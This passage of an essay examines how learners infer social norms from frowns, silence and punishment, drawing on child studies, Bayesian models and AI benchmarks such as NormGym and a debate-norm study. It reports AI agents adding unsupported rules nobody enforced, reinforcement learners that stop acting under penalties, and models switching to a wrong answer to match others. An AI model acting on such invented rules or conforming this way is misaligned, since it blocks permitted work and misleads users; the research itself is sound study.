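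This assumes that somebody saw the pan. In an empty kitchen, silence is certain whether or not there is a rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing. If there is an even chance that a colleague saw each pan and she can't tell which ones, it takes about 50 silences to offset one frown. If five colleagues see every pan and react independently, it takes about five. But people at a full table may each wait for someone else to speak, which would make their silence weaker evidence.

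A learner who counts only frowns can therefore badly misjudge which rules exist. Suppose that over a few months her colleagues see 200 abandoned pans and frown at four, and see five abandoned mugs and frown at one. Pans drew more frowns, but colleagues frowned at only 2% of them, compared with 20% of the mugs. At the rates above, this evidence multiplies the odds of a rule about mugs by about 7 and divides the odds of a rule about pans by about 13,000.

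Vinitsky and colleagues avoid this mistake because their public record includes the opportunities to sanction that agents let pass. They count each of these as approval, which seems generous when they apply the idea to drivers who don't honk, since a silent driver may just be distracted. They acknowledge that the definitions could be reversed, so that a reward shows approval and the lack of one shows disapproval. They chose their version because most research on norms is about negative sanctions.

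The enforcement view also differs from the evidence view on whether a rule can survive a long silence. If colleagues ignore every abandoned pan for a year, the rule has lapsed on the enforcement view, whatever they privately think. On the evidence view, they may still share the rule but not bother to enforce it.

### Trainers whose silence means "wrong"

People differ in what they mean by silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) found this in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, when they asked people to train a cartoon dog online. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one edge of the screen, and the dog had to run towards that edge. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Paid participants in later studies did the same task, sometimes with a robot, a snake or an arrow in place of the dog.

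| Trainer's habit, in Loftin and colleagues | What silence suggests | Volunteers' sessions | Paid participants' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards right moves and punishes wrong ones | Little | 93 | 446 |
| Rewards right moves, ignores wrong ones | The move was wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Ignores right moves, punishes wrong ones | The move was right | 6 | 4 |
| Seldom responds | Little | 3 | 10 |

The researchers recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, and many dog trainers reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. This probably explains much of the difference between the last two columns.

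In their model, the trainer misjudges a move with probability ε. He then stays silent with probability μ₊ if he thinks the move was right and μ₋ if he thinks it was wrong:

P(silence | right move) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong move) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose a trainer stays silent after 10% of the moves he thinks are right and 90% of those he thinks are wrong, and misjudges 5% of moves. The probability of silence is then 0.14 after a right move and 0.86 after a wrong one, so one silence divides the odds that the move was right by about six. If he instead stays silent after 90% of the moves he thinks are right and 10% of those he thinks are wrong, one silence multiplies the odds by about six.

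A learner doesn't know the trainer's habits at first, but Loftin and colleagues built a program that infers them. Once it has learned the right move in some situations from explicit rewards and punishments, it can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves there. It then uses the difference to interpret other silences. With human trainers, it learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, against 23% for a version that ignored silence. In another study, with fewer experienced dog trainers, the version that ignored silence succeeded in 53% of sessions, while two programs that treated feedback as points to collect succeeded in 17% and 19%.

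Loftin and colleagues also simulated a trainer who punished most mistakes and seldom rewarded anything. A program that knew this habit needed an average of 11 explicit responses to identify the right behaviour out of 192 possibilities. The program that had to infer the habit needed 15, and the one that ignored silence needed 37. A program that assumed the opposite habit failed in most runs.

The newcomer's colleagues are less helpful than this trainer. If they frown at one violation in ten and never praise compliance, μ₋ is 0.9 and μ₊ is 1. Loftin et al. call such a trainer inactive and left this type out of the simulation. With the same 5% error rate, the probability of silence is 0.995 after a right move and 0.905 after a wrong one. The ratio is again 0.91, so knowing her colleagues' habits precisely would hardly help her interpret a single silence.

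People also change how they respond to mistakes over time. One participant let mistakes pass at first because the dog was "new" to the task, and punished them later. If colleagues make the same allowance for a new employee, she can learn even less from their silence in her first week.

Trainers may also fall silent because the learner has formed a good habit. COACH, the training method from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, accounts for this by comparing each act with what the learner usually does, so silence after a habitual good act means she should carry on. But if she always leaves dirty pans, one more is no worse than usual, and silence may only mean that her colleagues have given up on correcting her.

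### What people assume about acts nobody has mentioned

Each silence is weak evidence, so the newcomer's beliefs about an act nobody has objected to depend mainly on what she assumed beforehand. People who have learned only prohibitions tend to assume that everything else is allowed, a default that Gaus and Nichols call natural liberty in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*. After learning only permissions, people tend to assume that everything else is forbidden.

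*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the experiments behind this finding with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm whose "Rules of Mice" book had only two rules. Half read that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn, and the rest read that mice were allowed to visit those barns. Participants then rated from 1 to 6 whether a mouse could visit the green barn. The average rating was 5.74 after the prohibitions and 1.93 after the permissions.

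These answers make sense if people expect a teacher to choose the most informative rules. On a farm where almost everything was forbidden, a teacher could more quickly list what was allowed. *Unspoken Rules* found that people who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to assume a new act was allowed, but that people were less inclined to assume this when the act might do harm.

Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, deny that such experiments show a nearly universal presumption of liberty, which Gaus wanted to use in political philosophy. Applying the experiments to sanctions raises another problem. The newcomer has much less reason than the participants to treat her list of rules as complete, because nobody has told her that the kitchen has only two rules, and her colleagues didn't choose their frowns to cover the important ones.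 She may well assume that everything else is allowed anyway, since frowns resemble prohibitions.

Young children seem less ready than adults to assume that an action is allowed when no rule mentions it. Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six. After hearing two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said Marky could enter the green barn, with older children more likely to say so. After hearing that mice had to enter the red and yellow barns, 23 of 33 said it was not okay to enter the green one. Most adults who read similar obligations did not think the green barn was forbidden.

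### Norms that children infer from a single act

Three-year-olds can infer a norm even when nobody has stated a rule or sanctioned anyone. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 48 children each. An adult took objects out of a bag and did something arbitrary with them, such as pulling a piece of bark towards her with a hooked branch. A puppet then got the same result in a different way. In the second experiment, the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, to make clear that they had no proper use.

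| Adult's act | Protests in four trials, adult's own bag | Protests in four trials, rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Done on purpose by a stranger nearby | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Done by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children protested more when the adult had acted on purpose, even if she hadn't been showing them anything. In an earlier study, *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, three-year-olds relied on a cue in how the adult behaved. Schmidt and colleagues used the rubbish bag to try to remove every such cue, and some children still objected.

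But most trials drew no protest, perhaps because some children were shy. The researchers also counted as protest remarks such as "Not like this!", which could express a preference for the first way of playing rather than a belief about a norm. The children had also practised correcting the puppet in a warm-up, though this can't explain why they objected less after an accident. If we accept the researchers' interpretation, a learner doesn't need sanctions to form a belief about a norm. This is hard to explain on the simple reward view, because nobody had rewarded or punished the children for anything to do with the objects.

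But the norm the children inferred did not exist. If learners readily invent norms, they may need other people's reactions mainly to discover which of their norms are wrong. Silence would then help, because a child who sees people pull bark in different ways without complaint can gradually drop the rule. At the frown rates above, a child who began with odds of 3 to 1 for the rule would need to see about 23 unpunished violations to reach 1 to 3. Children may also extend norms too widely. *Is children's norm learning rational?*, a meta-analysis covering 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, found that their inferences either fitted the evidence or leaned towards applying new norms to everyone.

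### When everyone complies

The better a norm works, the fewer frowns the newcomer has to learn from. If people abandon one pan a week and colleagues frown 10% of the time, she sees about one frown every ten weeks, even if she is always in the kitchen. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues built may have forgotten a violation after suppressing it for this reason.

On the evidence view, compliance can be evidence of a rule even when nobody frowns, provided the newcomer knows what people would do without the rule. If they would wash 70% of pans immediately without a rule and 99% with one, each washed pan multiplies the odds of a rule by about 1.4, and seven washed pans are slightly stronger evidence than one frown. If they would wash 95% anyway, she needs to see about 56 washed pans to match a frown. When nobody is tempted to do the forbidden thing, she learns nothing from compliance.

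A simple reward learner can't learn from watching other people wash up. She keeps the estimate she formed at her last office of the reward for leaving a pan unwashed, until she leaves one and someone reacts. If everyone else complies, she is also the person most likely to break the rule. Her first mistake may be the only test of the rule in months, and if her colleagues say nothing, they may learn something about their own norm too.

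### An experiment to separate the four readings

An experimenter could separate the four readings by letting participants watch members of an unfamiliar group repeatedly do something that draws no reaction. The participants' own earnings would stay the same.

In one comparison, another member either sees the act or is out of the room. On the simple reward view, participants should learn the same thing in both cases. On the evidence and enforcement views, they should learn only from the silence of someone who saw the act. To test the message view, the experimenter would also vary whether this witness knows that participants are watching him. If he doesn't know, his silence is still evidence about the rule and a missed opportunity to sanction, but he can't be using it to tell them anything.

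To separate the evidence and enforcement views, researchers could then tell participants that every member privately thinks the act is wrong but will never object to it. On the evidence view, participants should become more confident that the group shares a rule. On the enforcement view, they should conclude that the group has no such norm and be no more willing to object to the act themselves.

Participants would have their own assumptions about what silence means, so the experimenter would first have to show them how the witness responds to acts they already know to be right or wrong.

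## How a learner works out which behaviour was sanctioned

The newcomer's first attribution problem was working out why her colleague had frowned. The reason could have been the smell of frying, her use of someone else's pan, the dirty pan in the sink or her leaving without a word.

Suppose she thinks all four are equally likely. As before, colleagues frown at 10% of the acts that break a rule and at 1% of the acts that don't. Her conclusion about the dirty pan should depend on what she sees next.

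| What she sees next | Her belief that the dirty pan was the offence |
|---|---|
| A frown at someone who did all four things | Stays at 25% |
| A frown at someone who left his own soup pan dirty but said goodbye | Rises to 77% |
| A frown at someone who fried an egg, washed his own pan and said goodbye | Falls to 8% |
| No reaction to someone who left his own soup pan dirty but said goodbye | Falls to 23% |

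She could create useful contrasts herself by changing one habit at a time, though she would risk more frowns. But people often fail to work out which action was punished, even in simple cases. Most of the students in the pirate game failed with just two planets.

She could also avoid the problem by copying everything her colleagues do. If she washes the pan, wipes the hob, says goodbye and hangs her mug with the handle to the left, she will probably follow the rule without knowing which of these it requires.

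### Children who copy unnecessary steps

If an adult taps a box twice before opening it, many children will tap it too, even when the tapping plainly does nothing. Psychologists call this over-imitation. One explanation is that children wrongly think the tapping helps to open the box. Kenward and colleagues (2010) argued that norm learning is a better explanation, and that children copy the tapping because they think this is how one ought to open the box. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also found that their results fitted a norm-based explanation better than confusion about causes or a wish to bond with the adult.

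If children copy because they suspect a norm, they should copy less when they have a good reason not to. Keupp and colleagues reported in 2016 that preschoolers copied fewer useless steps when copying had a downside for them. Wynn and colleagues use this result as a standard for AI systems. But when an adult has made a goal explicit, such as building a tower, children have kept copying the adult's actions even though they lost marshmallows by doing so. Children also copy differently depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a convention, according to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*.

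Not everyone accepts the norm-based explanation. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, children and adults copied useless actions even though they didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the person they copied. This fits a simpler strategy called "copy all, refine later", in which people copy everything first and drop the useless parts as they gain experience. A newcomer could also learn norms this way, but only if she sometimes leaves out a step and notices that nobody disapproves.

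### Fifty arbitrary rules in a simulated café

*NormGym*, released in November 2026, tests whether AI agents can work out which behaviour was sanctioned when they can't already know the norm. Six to ten agents move around a grid laid out as a café. Each has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. One agent, the newcomer, is the AI system under test, and simple planning programs control the others. A hidden norm applies to all of them, and any agent that breaks it is marked for one step with a red X that every agent can see. One of the programs ignores the norm, so the newcomer can learn from its violations.

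The 50 norms are arbitrary, so knowledge of real cafés doesn't help. They belong to four families.

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes two steps to the right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

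If an orange agent gets a red X as it leaves by the left door on turn 37, the offence could have been using that door, leaving on an odd-numbered turn, or using that door while orange.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it sees a picture and a description of the scene, chooses a move, and writes down what it thinks the norm is. Its final belief then stays fixed for six new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a bank or a library. In every episode, the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means the newcomer completes both parts of its task without any violations.

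| Learner | Joint success, café | Joint success, unfamiliar place | Task completion, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
| Reinforcement learners trained from scratch | 8.0–12.7% | 2.0% | 10.7–16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm in its instructions | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
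| Best human attempt at each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The three leading models could nearly always do the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty was finding out the norm, not following it. It succeeded in 21% of café episodes with queueing norms, compared with 67% for Opus 5, but did better than Opus 5 on allocation norms.

The human figure does not show that people are better at this than the models, because it counts only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The researchers wanted to check that the norms were learnable, not to measure average ability. If the norms were equally hard and attempts were independent, the best of four people would succeed 88% of the time even if a typical person succeeded only 41% of the time.

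A learner that is penalised but can't work out which behaviour caused the penalty may avoid acting at all, as the reinforcement learners sometimes did. The researchers trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps. Each network gained 10 points for each part of the task and lost 20 for each violation. The networks waited on about 55% of steps in the café, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the networks finished the task almost every time. With the penalties in place, most of their few successes came from access norms, where the offence depends only on which square an agent enters.

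### What the models learned from

The language models' beliefs improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both that and their own experience. The stronger models improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept committing violations they could have learned more from.

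In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it dropped the rule only when one of its own moves drew a red X. Every violation in *NormGym* draws an immediate sanction, so one of those 173 moves was enough to refute the rule. The model may not have had that information, but even at the frown rates in the office kitchen, 173 unsanctioned moves would divide the odds of the rule by about 14 million. A short memory doesn't explain the mistake either, because the model kept a record of the last ten steps, which would have contained about 30 of these moves.

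However, the design may explain some of the difference between firsthand and secondhand learning. When the newcomer broke the norm, the prompt included a text notice of the violation, and the agent's memory recorded it. Sanctions on other agents appeared mainly as a red X in the picture. A model that reads text better than images would therefore learn more from its own mistakes here, even if it had no general difficulty learning from the mistakes of others.

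The models also learned rules that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used to classify the rules in each model's final beliefs, labelled 43% of Opus 5's rules as unsupported additions. Another 29% just repeated the instructions. In one case, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, probably because the test hardly penalises extra rules. Avoiding a harmless corner only loses an agent a few steps, whereas missing the real rule makes it fail. Joint success therefore measures whether a model's beliefs include enough of the norm for it to comply, but not whether it has attributed the sanctions correctly.

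Training made a small model much better at the exercises themselves but helped little in the full café test. The researchers trained the model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. In one exercise, its accuracy at judging whether another agent's move broke an unfamiliar norm rose from 53% to 80%. In the café test, the best version succeeded in only 7 of 51 episodes, up from none, and its beliefs still hardly changed when it saw others sanctioned. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

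### Agents that copy habits along with rules

In October 2026, Wynn and colleagues used a debate to test how a learner works out which behaviour was sanctioned. A small language model, the newcomer, joins two others to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The two members follow one of 48 norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, starting with the invented word "gramblix", or writing "drendal" in place of "and". If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, the members reply "No response." without saying what was wrong. They also withhold their reasoning, which would have helped the newcomer answer the question.

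The newcomer debates 50 questions, at first mostly watching and then mostly taking part. A newcomer that kept only a record of its last ten debates largely failed to follow the norms, even with Claude Sonnet. The researchers therefore built four versions of a normative module, an extra step in which a model edits the newcomer's message before the others see it.

| Module | How it works | Designed to use refusals |
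|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to resemble the members' messages | No |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down a rule based on the members' messages, then applies it | No |
| Theory of Mind | Infers what each member believes the norm is and whether they are enforcing it | Yes |
| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that drew refusals | Yes |

Direct Edit followed the norms most reliably, about 61% of the time, even though it never states a rule and isn't designed to use refusals. A newcomer can evidently do fairly well in this setting by imitation. Some of the failures probably had little to do with attribution, since a model could know that a norm required an exact count and still miscount. Across the modules, the newcomer followed norms that required adding a symbol or phrase 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count, such as using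 the word "true" exactly twice, only 17% of the time.

To test whether newcomers identified the norm or only imitated members, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but individual members also had a habit of using a star, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt, but then wrote that every response must include all four. In another community, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module identified "velmish" as the norm. In general, the better a newcomer followed the norm, the more habits it copied. The two modules that use refusals copied habits less than the others did, but still copied some.

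Copying everything is a sensible way to avoid refusals if copying has no downside. The newcomer misses a useful reply if it leaves out the lightning bolt, but loses almost nothing by adding an unnecessary star. However, a newcomer that always includes everything never finds out what happens without the star. It can still learn from the members, since one of them may leave out the other's habit and get an answer anyway, but the models in the café found this kind of secondhand learning hard.

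Wynn and colleagues therefore made it harder for the newcomer to copy the members. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that could tell norms from habits should have dropped the habits and kept the norm. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editing model.

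They conclude that the models were copying indiscriminately all along, whereas children copy less when copying has drawbacks. This is plausible, but they infer continued copying largely from the fall in the scores. The long-winded habits also filled the members' messages with irrelevant text, which could have made a single emoji harder to notice. One could check this by giving the members the same sonnets and removing the word limit. If the newcomer still missed the emoji, the drawbacks of copying wouldn't explain it.

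### Whether the models imitate or infer

*NormGym* reached a more favourable conclusion about imitation. It retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms where the model had always succeeded, but gave every other agent an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move or always using the same door. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. When the norm was a ban on the bottom door, though, it interpreted the pauses as a system of queueing and giving way, and missed the ban.

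The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Café with an irrelevant habit | Debate with irrelevant habits |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | GPT-5.6 Sol | Small newcomer with an editing module |
| Norms | Eight that the model had already mastered | Included norms that the learner often failed to follow |
| Who has the habit | Every other agent | Individual members |
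| Whose violations the learner sees | Its own and other agents' | Only its own |
| What the researchers measured | Joint success and stated beliefs | How often the newcomer copied a habit |

The choice of norms favours GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model that has mastered a norm had enough evidence to identify it, and one extra habit may not be enough to confuse it. The difference in what the researchers measured matters even more. An agent could copy the habit of pausing after every move, still leave by the right door, and have perfect joint success.

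The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.6 Sol can usually find an easy norm when others have an irrelevant habit, but that doesn't show that it ignores the habit. The unsupported rules in Opus 5's beliefs look much like the star and "velmish" in the debate, because in both cases the model found at least part of the norm and added things that nobody enforced. Stronger models may be better at keeping the real rule without being much better at discarding these additions. To find out, researchers could run the same model in both settings and count the habits it copies in each.

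The two studies are also not fully independent. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed the concept of normative competence, and Seokhyun Baek co-wrote both, and the studies share assumptions about what a norm is and what a competent newcomer should do. Models newer than those in either study are already in use, so the scores may understate what AI agents can do now.

### An objection to tests of this kind

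Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that researchers studying norms in language models usually either look for human abilities in the models or tell the models what is at stake. They discuss other studies, but their criticism also applies to these two tests. If a prompt tells an agent to collect as many points as possible, the experiment doesn't show what the agent would treat as important without that instruction.

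In both tests, the newcomer learns from its prompt what is at stake. The café prompt sets out the rewards and penalties, and the debate prompt encourages the newcomer to seek discussion and to find ways to restart it if the others won't engage. Nobody would tell an AI agent in an office how many points it loses when someone replies coldly. If the agent doesn't see the cold reply as a problem, it won't look for the cause, so a test that removes the need to recognise the problem may overestimate how well agents would learn real norms.

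Anagnou and Salge also propose a stricter definition, in which a norm is a regularity in a group's behaviour that persists because of how members treat each other, and similar groups must be able to settle on different regularities. To test the first part, researchers would remove the members' means of rewarding and punishing each other and see whether the regularity disappears. In the café it would remain, because the planning programs avoid forbidden moves that their designers ruled out, and the red X comes from the environment. The members of the debate likewise follow their rule because the researchers told them to. By this definition, neither community has a norm, only a rule that the researchers imposed.

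Whether a reaction comes from the group or from a program arguably makes little difference to the newcomer, which has to connect it with a behaviour either way. If so, the models do fail at attribution, but the tests are weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a community that maintains its own norms and could change them in response to the newcomer.

The other half of the criticism, about looking for human abilities, partly applies to the comparison with children. A machine might learn norms well in a way that no child does, and if Direct Edit satisfied a community by copying, it would be odd to call this a failure just because it never represented the rule. But the test with wasteful habits doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model, because a newcomer that uses up its 200 words on a sonnet and leaves out the lightning bolt has failed by the community's own standard.

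Anagnou and Salge also discuss an experiment that suggests why language models might copy habits nobody enforces. Zhu and colleagues asked models questions they could answer correctly, but first showed them the answers of several simulated participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer, although the participants couldn't reward or punish anyone. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the models learned this tendency from text written by people who had reason to care what others thought. If the same tendency makes a newcomer copy a star or "velmish", its copying isn't a mistaken attribution, because it isn't a response to sanctions. Researchers could test this in the debate by having the members answer every message, whether or not it follows the norm, and checking whether the newcomer copies their habits just as often.

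## Whose disapproval a learner should trust

A newcomer who knows exactly which act drew a sanction still has to interpret the sanction. Suppose the office manager tells off a colleague for leaving a pan to soak overnight. The newcomer may conclude that people here mustn't leave pans to soak, or that the manager has something against this colleague. The telling-off is evidence about both the act and the manager, and what the newcomer learns about one depends on what she already believes about the other.

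### Judging the act and the punisher together

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, modelled how people draw both conclusions at once. Their observer assumes that an authority weighs three things before choosing a punishment *p*: what it would cost or bring the authority, how much it would hurt the offender, and how well it fits the wrongness of the act. Leaving out some scaling constants, the value of *p* to the authority is

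U(*p*) = *a*₁ × own gain or loss + *a*₂ × effect on the offender + *a*₃ × fit

The fit is best when the harm to the offender matches the wrongness of the act, and gets worse if the punishment is too lenient or too harsh. The weights describe the authority's motives. A selfish authority has a high *a*₁, and one who cares about justice has a high *a*₃. The middle weight, *a*₂, is positive for an authority who wants to protect the offender and negative for one who wants to hurt him. The authority usually picks the option with the highest value.

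The observer sees only the punishment and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(wrongness, motives | *p*) ∝ P(*p* | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

Different combinations of an act's wrongness and the punisher's motives can explain the same punishment, so a learner's firm belief about one affects what she concludes about the other. If a newcomer is harshly told off for soaking pans, she will conclude that soaking them is a serious matter if she is sure the manager is fair, or that the manager is unfair if she is sure soaking them is harmless.

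Radkani and colleagues tested the model in three preregistered experiments with 1,254 American adults. Participants read about imaginary societies in which, for example, an authority named Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". They rated how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority, both before and after learning what the authority did.

In the first experiment (358 people), participants who knew nothing about the act but knew that the authority cared about justice rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale when it was punished than when it wasn't. The difference was roughly half as large when the authority didn't particularly care about justice. Participants who already knew that the act was harmful changed their opinion of the authority instead. They rated an authority who punished it about 2.2 points more concerned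 with justice than one who did nothing. Among participants who knew that the act was harmless, punishing it made the authority seem about 1.5 points less concerned with justice.

In the second experiment (535 people), the authority was either an ally or a competitor of the offender. Participants tended to learn more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor let it pass, though the result was borderline in one of the two conditions. The newcomer should therefore take the telling-off more seriously if the manager and the colleague are good friends. In the third experiment (361 people), participants saw authorities who acted against their own interests as less selfish and more concerned with justice.

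Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to the first experiment and then used it to predict the average changes in belief in the other two. Its predictions about the wrongness of the act correlated with the results at 0.87, compared with 0.70 for a regression that used only the harm to the offender. For the authority's concern with justice, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.45. These results count against any account in which people learn only from how much a punishment hurts.

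People seem to reason similarly about real sanctions. Radkani and Saxe (2023) cite a study in which severe punishment for academic cheating did not increase disapproval of cheating among students who distrusted their institution. They also cite research on young adults in the early 2000s, when record companies were taking legal action over shared music files. Those who had never shared files judged file sharing more unethical when they read about harsher sanctions, while those who had shared files judged it less unethical.

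### How one punishment can divide people

An example with invented numbers shows how people can reason correctly from the same punishment and end up further apart. Suppose an act is as likely to be wrong as not. A fair authority punishes wrong acts 90% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time, while a biased authority punishes 70% of the time either way. One observer thinks there is a 90% chance that this authority is fair. For her, the probability of a punishment is

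0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88 if the act is wrong

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16 if it is harmless

After seeing a punishment, her belief that the act was wrong rises from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.16), or about 0.85. For an observer who gives fairness only a 10% chance, the two probabilities are 0.72 and 0.64, so her belief rises only to 0.53. The two observers agreed about the act until they saw the authority punish it. If they see it punish the same kind of act three more times, their beliefs rise to 0.96 and 0.57, so the gap widens.

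Observers who disagree about an act can also come to disagree about the authority that punishes it. Suppose two other observers both think there is a 50% chance that the authority is fair, but one is 90% sure that the act is wrong and the other is 90% sure that it is harmless. After the authority punishes the act four times, the first observer puts the chance that the authority is fair at 71%, and the second puts it at 21%. They still disagree about the act, with the first putting the chance that it is wrong at 97% and the second at 29%.

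Radkani and colleagues found the same pattern in a fourth experiment, with 165 people. Participants read that an authority had harshly punished daxing on four consecutive days.

| What the two groups believed at first | Final gap on whether the act was wrong | Final gap on whether the authority was just |
|---|---|---|
| One thought the act wrong; the other was unsure but trusted the authority | 0.05 points | 0.31 points |
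| One thought the act wrong; the other thought it harmless | 2.00 points | 1.66 points |

People also differ in how much they trust an authority they know nothing about. In the first experiment, participants with more authoritarian attitudes started out believing the authorities were more just and the acts more wrong. In simulations of further punishments, these differences persisted or grew.

These participants read short stories about authorities, and the researchers measured their beliefs rather than their behaviour. The newcomer mostly hears disapproval from equals, whom she may judge differently from authorities. Punishment never convinced participants that an act was better than they had thought. Radkani and colleagues suggest that this would happen only if observers expected the authority to suppress good behaviour.

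Authorities and offenders may be especially likely to misunderstand each other. Radkani and Saxe speculate that authorities are often confident of their own good motives, while offenders are more confident about whether their act was wrong. The manager may think he has made the rule about pans clear, when the colleague has learned only that the manager dislikes him.

### When the learner knows nothing about the punisher

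In her first week, the newcomer knows little about who is fair. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw, in *Crime Because Punishment?*, tested what people infer when they know only that an act is punished. They asked 270 adults to imagine an alien planet where "blicking" is punished and "gomping" is not, or where blicking makes an alien disliked and gomping doesn't. Of those who heard about punishment, 90% thought the punished act was morally worse and 92% thought it was more harmful, though nobody had told them who did the punishing or why. People seem to trust punishers by default. In Radkani and Saxe's pilot study, participants without any information also leaned towards thinking that authorities cared about justice.

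The kind of disapproval also affects what people infer about an act. In a third version, one act led only to punishment and the other only to dislike. Participants split evenly over which was morally worse, but 65% thought the punished act was more harmful, and 19% the disliked one. In a second study, with 125 people, 63% thought the disliked act was more disgusting, and 15% the punished one. A newcomer who microwaves fish may therefore be more likely to think it disgusting if her colleagues avoid her, and harmful if they tell her off.

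The effect is weaker for acts that people already know something about. Bregant and colleagues told 404 adults that four acts were illegal in most places but that only some were usually punished. Participants rated the harm from 0 to 100.

| Act, in Bregant and colleagues | Harm if usually punished | Harm if usually not punished |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a switchblade | 47 | 35 |
| Bringing firewood into a state park from elsewhere | 42 | 32 |
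| Taking a shortcut through private land | 33 | 28 |
| Taking home things an employer plans to throw away | 23 | 21 |

Only the first two differences were clearly more than chance. Children may rely more heavily on punishment. In an earlier study that Bregant and colleagues describe, children aged five to eight overwhelmingly said that stealing was not "bad" in a world where thieves were never punished.

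If people take punishment as a sign of harm, a learner can pick up a silly rule along with a false reason for it. Someone whose colleagues snap at her for hanging a mug on the wrong hook may assume that doing so causes trouble for somebody, and then repeat this explanation to the next newcomer.

### How groups come to punish the wrong things

Trusting punishers by default works well if groups mostly punish harmful acts, but punishment can support other rules just as easily. Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. A newcomer who washes her pans only to avoid frowns would leave them dirty if her colleagues frowned at washing up, even if that rule helped nobody. The simulated agents who settled on blue berries, which none of them preferred, had a rule of this kind. Real examples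 include codes of revenge and vendetta, which *The Evolution of Norms* cites against the idea that every norm benefits its group.

A harmful rule still needs people to enforce it, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that those who obey a rule but never punish can leave the punishing to others. Axelrod (1986) suggested that groups may solve this with a metanorm, a norm that requires people to enforce another norm. But metanorms can sustain harmful rules as well as good ones. If colleagues disapprove of anyone who lets an offence pass, even those who see no point in the rule have a reason to enforce it.

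People sometimes punish behaviour that helps their group. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game much like Fehr and Gächter's with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players could pay one token to take three from another member of their group. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. This was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat.

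| City, from least to most punishment of cooperators | Average contribution without punishment, out of 20 | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across the 16 cities, the more players punished cooperators, the less everyone contributed when punishment was possible (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five cities, allowing punishment had no reliable effect on contributions. Low contributors also responded less to punishment in cities where players often punished cooperators. Herrmann and colleagues suggest this may be because giving more is less attractive if people may punish that too.

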